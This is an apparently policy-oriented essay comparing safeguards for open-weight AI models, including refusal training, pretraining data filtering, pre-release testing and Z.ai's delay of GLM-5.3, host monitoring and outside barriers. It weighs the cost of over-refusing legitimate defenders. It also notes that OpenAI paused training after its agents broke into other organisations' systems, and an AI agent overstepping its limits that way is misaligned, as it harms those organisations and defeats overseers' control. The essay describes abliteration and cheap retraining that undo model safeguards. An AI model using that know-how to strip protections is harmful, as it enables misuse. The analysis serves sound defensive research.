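The same formulas can be used to estimate how strict refusals should be. Suppose a serious intrusion costs $10 million, a model raises its chance of success by 0.05, and one refused attacker in ten finds nothing equivalent. Refusing an attacker prevents $50,000 of harm on average (s × u × L). If refusing a defender wastes a day of work worth $500, a stricter rule is justified when it refuses at least one attacker for every 100 defenders. If the release of a good open model lowers s to 0.01, the rule has to refuse at least one attacker for every ten defenders. These inputs are invented,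 but for the worst biological procedures the equivalent threshold was one attacker for every 40,000 legitimate users at the same $500 cost. Broad refusals are therefore much harder to justify in cybersecurity, where a large share of the people asking about flaws want to fix them.

Developers can reduce this problem by checking who is asking. Anthropic routes requests that both attackers and defenders might make through a verification programme, according to Guru and colleagues, so that approved security workers can keep using its models. This doesn't help an organisation that first needs the programme during a break-in, unless approval takes minutes. Such organisations will probably still fall back on open-weight models, and some already consider them good enough. The security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like"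 cybersecurity work.

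## Choosing which safeguards to spread

Funders, regulators and safety teams could promote other safeguards alongside or instead of refusal training. The table compares seven safeguards by whom they stop, whether they still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, what they cost the developer, and whether a developer who cares little about safety would adopt them.

| Safeguard | Whom it stops | After the weights are public | Cost to the developer | Would a careless developer adopt it? |
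|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | People who state a harmful aim and give up easily | Stays in the original, but a stripped copy appears within days | Low with public data, millions of dollars for the strongest versions | Usually |
| Filtering dangerous data before training | People who need the model's own knowledge | Holds until someone retrains the model on the missing material | About 1% of training computation, plus some skill in biology | Perhaps |
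| Worst-case testing before release | Nobody directly, but it can stop a release | Results go out of date as attacks improve | A research team and computing time | Rarely |
| Delayed release | Everyone except chosen partners, until the release date | Ends | Lost customers and attention | For a few weeks at most |
| Screening by companies that host models | Casual users, and attackers who rent computers | Works on copies that pass through the host | Little, since the host pays | The host decides |
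| Account monitoring | Persistent users of hosted models | Works only where a provider runs the model | Staff, computing and some loss of customers' privacy | In a basic form |
| Barriers outside AI | Anyone who needs the protected step, with or without AI | Unaffected | None | No adoption needed |

Data filtering is the strongest alternative to refusal training for open-weight models, because its effects are also built into the downloaded model and take more work to undo.

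### Training a model without the dangerous material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) gave the fullest public account of data filtering. Researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text with documents related to biological weapons removed. Any later difference between the models should come from the filter, which makes this a cleaner comparison than any published for refusal training in a large model.

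The filter works in two stages because running a language model over hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computation. In the first stage, a simple program searched all the training text for specialist terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to separate hazardous biology from the harmless kind. More than 91% of documents never reached the classifier. The whole job took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation that model training did. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

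The unfiltered model got about half the questions right on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models scored near chance in that format, and their general knowledge and reasoning didn't measurably decline.

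O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the hazardous documents they had missed, for 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Protections that developers add after the main training run usually fail within a few hundred steps, so the researchers estimate that filtering is more than ten times as resistant to this kind of training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous material.

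Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the dangerous knowledge they lacked. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own business is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident, although it can easily weaken the model's refusals by accident.

### The price of putting the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps cost very little. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one full attack on the 2025 models took about ten hours on a single processor and cost roughly $50. They also treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported that their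 models withstood that many.

Finding the right text may cost much more than the computing. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something comparable. But if one skilled biologist retrained a popular model and uploaded it, everyone else could download the result, just as they now download models with refusals removed. More than 1,000 people already make and publish such models. Far fewer could assemble the missing biology text, and presumably fewer still would want to publish a model trained on it.

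These results come from small models, and studies in 2026 have tested whether filtering still works as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content, as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They tested filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn a subject from fragments, as GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English text. Their largest token-filtered model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. With both methods, this gap in computation widened as the models grew.

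Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models that predict the properties of proteins. Developers usually release these models openly. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Larger models fell further behind unfiltered ones on viruses, with almost no loss elsewhere. But retraining on the missing proteins restored performance, and cost only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

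That cost rose roughly in proportion to model size between the two largest models. If the trend continued, and if language models behaved the same way, restoring a model of 120 billion parameters, about the size of the larger gpt-oss, would cost $2,000 to $3,000. Most of the average loss came from one family, the retroviruses, while predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza barely got worse.

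Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, try to make the model's ignorance harder to undo. They filter out the unwanted text and also repeatedly adjust the model during the main training run so that it gets worse at predicting that text. At 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the stand-in, undoing this took more than 20 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone. A twentyfold increase would raise a $50 cost to $1,000, which would deter few serious attackers. Finding enough relevant text might be a larger obstacle for them.

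### What filtering leaves out

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, but no defence tested withstood an attack that combined it with retraining.

They argue that people who can find the right passage gain little from the model, since they could read the passage themselves. Zhang and colleagues' study gives this some support, because novices who received the key virology paper did no better with models than without them. But an AI agent with a web browser can also find the passage. A browser helped OpenAI's altered gpt-oss roughly match o3 on SecureBio's tests, despite its filtered training text. This shows how much help a filtered model can still give, but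 not that the filter failed, since its designers may have deliberately left in the general laboratory knowledge that those tests measure.

Filtering is also better at removing facts than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. They suspect that insulting someone, or attempting to help with a crime, doesn't require the kind of precise knowledge that a filter could remove. Developers therefore still need refusals for fraud, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. They can use both methods, since Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

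*Deep Ignorance* didn't test cyber skills, which would be much harder to remove by filtering training data. Text that teaches a model to find a flaw in a program also teaches it to fix one. A developer could remove published malware, but a model that understands programming well could work out much of what the malware would have taught it. Removing enough programming text to prevent that would ruin the model as a coding assistant.

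Models also gain some cyber skill from practice after the main training run. Axios reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Filtering the original training text would not affect skill gained this way. Z.ai could have left out the practice, but it promoted the resulting skill as a benefit to defenders.

### Testing before release, and Z.ai's two-week delay

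Worst-case testing, which OpenAI did for gpt-oss, measures what a capable attacker could do with a model after altering it. It protects people only if a bad result would change the decision to release. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary proposes a narrower test of how well a model resists abliteration. It also says that people can probably remove the guardrails from every open-weight model, so all of them would currently fail. Measuring what a model can do once its guardrails are removed would be more useful for a developer's decisions.

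The US government has taken up voluntary testing. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber abilities. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary objects that nobody seems to be planning systematic tests of how leading models respond to requests for help with a terrorist attack.

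A developer can also postpone a release to do more testing. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting software flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and open-source maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

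Outside tests give little sign of what the review changed. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic could still weaken its refusals by abliteration. If Z.ai strengthened the refusals, the change apparently didn't cover the kind of work that had prompted the delay. The review may have improved other things, such as the protections on Z.ai's hosted version.

The two-week delay itself probably helped more, though not by much. If repairs take six months on average, as in the earlier example, adding two weeks to a four-month lag raises the share of flaws repaired from 49% to about 52%. Defenders gain more if they use the new model during the delay to find flaws as well as repair them, which Z.ai's partner programme allowed. Outsiders can also check a promised two-week delay much more easily than a promise of stronger controls.

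### Hosts and barriers outside AI

Companies that host models, either for download or by running them for paying customers, can act after a developer has lost control of the weights. Staff at a download site can find and remove copies whose refusal training has been stripped out by searching for them, because uploaders advertise them. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, says that anyone can find uncensored models on Hugging Face by searching for the right keywords.

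Taking down models whose refusals have been stripped out mainly affects casual users. CBS News reports that anyone can remove a model's refusals, or "abliterate" it, with free online tools, and that this takes minutes for a small model. Someone who can follow instructions can make their own stripped copy if the original is available.

Companies that run models for customers have more influence over the largest models, because few individuals own the hardware to run them. An attacker who wants the most capable open-weight model will often have to rent computers, and the rental company can then monitor accounts much as Anthropic does. The Combating Terrorism Center commentary proposes legal duties for these companies. The duties wouldn't affect states or criminals with their own machines, and attackers could look for a rental company in a country without such rules. Monitoring customers' conversations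 also reduces their privacy, and privacy is a common reason for choosing open-weight models.

Barriers outside AI work even against someone whose model has been completely stripped of its safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that society already relies on such barriers, including synthetic biology services, cybersecurity providers and companies that control dangerous precursors such as fertiliser. It opposes treating safeguards inside models as a complete solution, and warns that proposed US rules could criminalise uploading or even downloading open models.

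Even a small improvement in these barriers can prevent a lot of harm. If checks on synthetic DNA orders made one necessary step of an attack 5% less likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 5% less likely to succeed, whether or not the attacker used AI. In the worked example, a reduction of that size prevents more than eight times as much harm as refusal training. The checks would also reduce harm from people who don't use a model, which the formula doesn't count.

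Faster patching does the same for cyberattacks. Cutting the average repair time from six months to three would let defenders fix 74% of the flaws within a four-month lag, the same share as doubling the lag to eight months would.

Outside barriers also have gaps. Many large DNA companies have screened orders voluntarily for years, but a buyer can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, much as a user can turn to a more permissive model after a refusal. Some attacks don't need synthetic DNA. Getting thousands of organisations to update old software is also hard, and AI developers, who create the extra need for protection, bear none of the cost.

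### Do developers adopt only what sells?

Developers might adopt safeguards that make a product easier to sell, whatever the effect on safety. If so, they would adopt protections against embarrassment but not costly protections against rare catastrophes.

In the worked example, the model refuses 800,000 fraud attempts and three mass-casualty attempts a year, with public benefits of $4 million and $60 million respectively. Suppose each answer that helps a fraudster costs the developer $5 in complaints and bad press, and each answer that helps a would-be mass murderer costs it $100,000. Refusing then saves the developer $4 million on fraud and $300,000 on mass-casualty attempts. The developer therefore has the full incentive to prevent fraud but only 0.5% of the right incentive to prevent catastrophe.

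Liability law can't fully close that gap, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion that contributes to a $1 trillion disaster can pay for at most 1% of the damage it helped cause.

Some of the evidence fits the argument well. Refusals of openly malicious requests, where compliance would look terrible in a screenshot, have spread to developers in several countries. Refusals of agentic cyber tasks, which security customers would dislike, have not spread, and neither have worst-case studies like OpenAI's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, also finds large differences in safety practice between developers and no common standards for release.

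But developers have adopted some protections that bring in few customers. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models, left viral material out of the training data, although virologists would have found the models more useful with it. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 over cyber risks. According to the Gazette, OpenAI said in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models over safety concerns, which must have cost it far more than a filter would.

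None of these cases is clear-cut. OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so it already had a reason to limit embarrassment. Z.ai acted while the US government was considering rules for open models. O'Brien and colleagues add that no developer had given precise details of what its filters removed or how well they worked. A company could therefore truthfully say that it filters while removing very little.

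Cost seems to explain the pattern at least as well as the kind of harm does. The protections that developers adopted without being prompted by an incident were mostly cheap. Casper says that the best training against jailbreaks usually takes more than a million processor-hours, or about $4 million at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2,900 processor-hours, or $12,000. Filtering 10 trillion tokens at the same rate would cost around $200,000.

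Careless developers are likely to copy the cheap form of refusal training, which is built on free datasets, and skip the expensive form that resists a persistent attacker. Careful filtering costs less than the expensive form, so it has a reasonable chance of spreading even though customers don't ask for it.

Developers could also adopt filtering without deciding to, by training on public data that someone else has filtered. *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment methods can serve censors, warns that people who filter or manipulate public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. The warning is fair, since a government could remove accounts of a massacre as easily as a researcher removes virology. But filtered public data could also extend a narrow biology filter to developers with no safety staff. Publishing a description of the subjects removed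 would let outsiders check that the filter was as narrow as its makers claimed.

### Should safety research be public?

Developers can't adopt safety methods they have never seen, so publishing safety research helps them, especially those without their own safety teams. Publication also exposes weaknesses. Because O'Brien and colleagues reported their attack in detail, Maiwald and colleagues could work out that it cost under $100, which anyone relying on data filtering needs to know. Casper, in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, lists 16 unsolved problems with the safety of open models and argues that researchers need openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

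One argument against spreading safety methods is that they often improve the product. Training on human ratings produced useful assistants as well as refusals, and K2-Horizon used direct preference optimisation to stop models repeating themselves. A reckless developer can copy such methods for free and spend the savings on making its models more capable. It can also train its model to pass the public safety tests, which gives customers and regulators less reason to prefer a competitor that spends more on protection.

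Publishing safety research can also help attackers directly. In 2024, safety researchers found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses, and others soon turned this finding into abliteration, a technique for removing refusals. But developers also learned that refusals were fragile, which was important to know, and someone else might have found the same thing within months.

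The main refusal training methods are already public, so the dispute now concerns new research. Whether publishing a method helps a reckless developer depends mostly on whether it makes a model more useful or only safer. A data filtering recipe gives such a developer almost no competitive advantage, so the case for publishing it is strong. The same is true of general descriptions of worst-case testing methods, but not of the details of successful attacks.

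The filtered material itself needs limited sharing, because a filter that removes hazardous documents can also collect them for someone who wants to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Evidence about particular attackers also needs limited sharing, because attackers could use a public list of warning signs to learn what to avoid. Anthropic already shares such information privately with governments and other companies.

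The risk of helping reckless developers is larger for research that makes models better at following instructions in general. Anyone deciding whether to publish such research would have to guess how much it would speed up reckless developers and how much safer it would make them, because there seem to be no good measurements of either. Methods useful only for protection avoid most of this difficulty.

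### Where a major attack might come from

Casper also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios. Casper told the Gazette that a major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He predicts that the first such event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one.

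This prediction is weaker than it may sound, because the two categories cover nearly every model except those from the most careful companies. It would be wrong if the attackers had used a well-protected hosted model. That could easily happen, since would-be attackers often use the chatbots they know best, and these tend to come from companies that spend heavily on protection.

The two possibilities call for different safeguards. If the most likely source is a poorly protected closed model, the most useful step is to persuade its developer to adopt the protections that better competitors already use. Casper lists limits on what the model can do, data filtering, training against jailbreaks, and monitoring of requests, answers and users. Refusal training is one part of the full set, which he describes as strong but not perfect.

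If the most likely source is an open-weight model, data filtering could still help against biological attacks, and outside barriers could help against both those and cyberattacks. Casper says that retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most, which agrees with the rough extrapolation from Maiwald and colleagues' results.

Casper doesn't say which source is more likely, but he expects open models to stay about six months behind closed ones, so he thinks an open-weight model could match the cyber abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. A filter applied to a model that starts training now would come too late, but software companies can still fix flaws before then.
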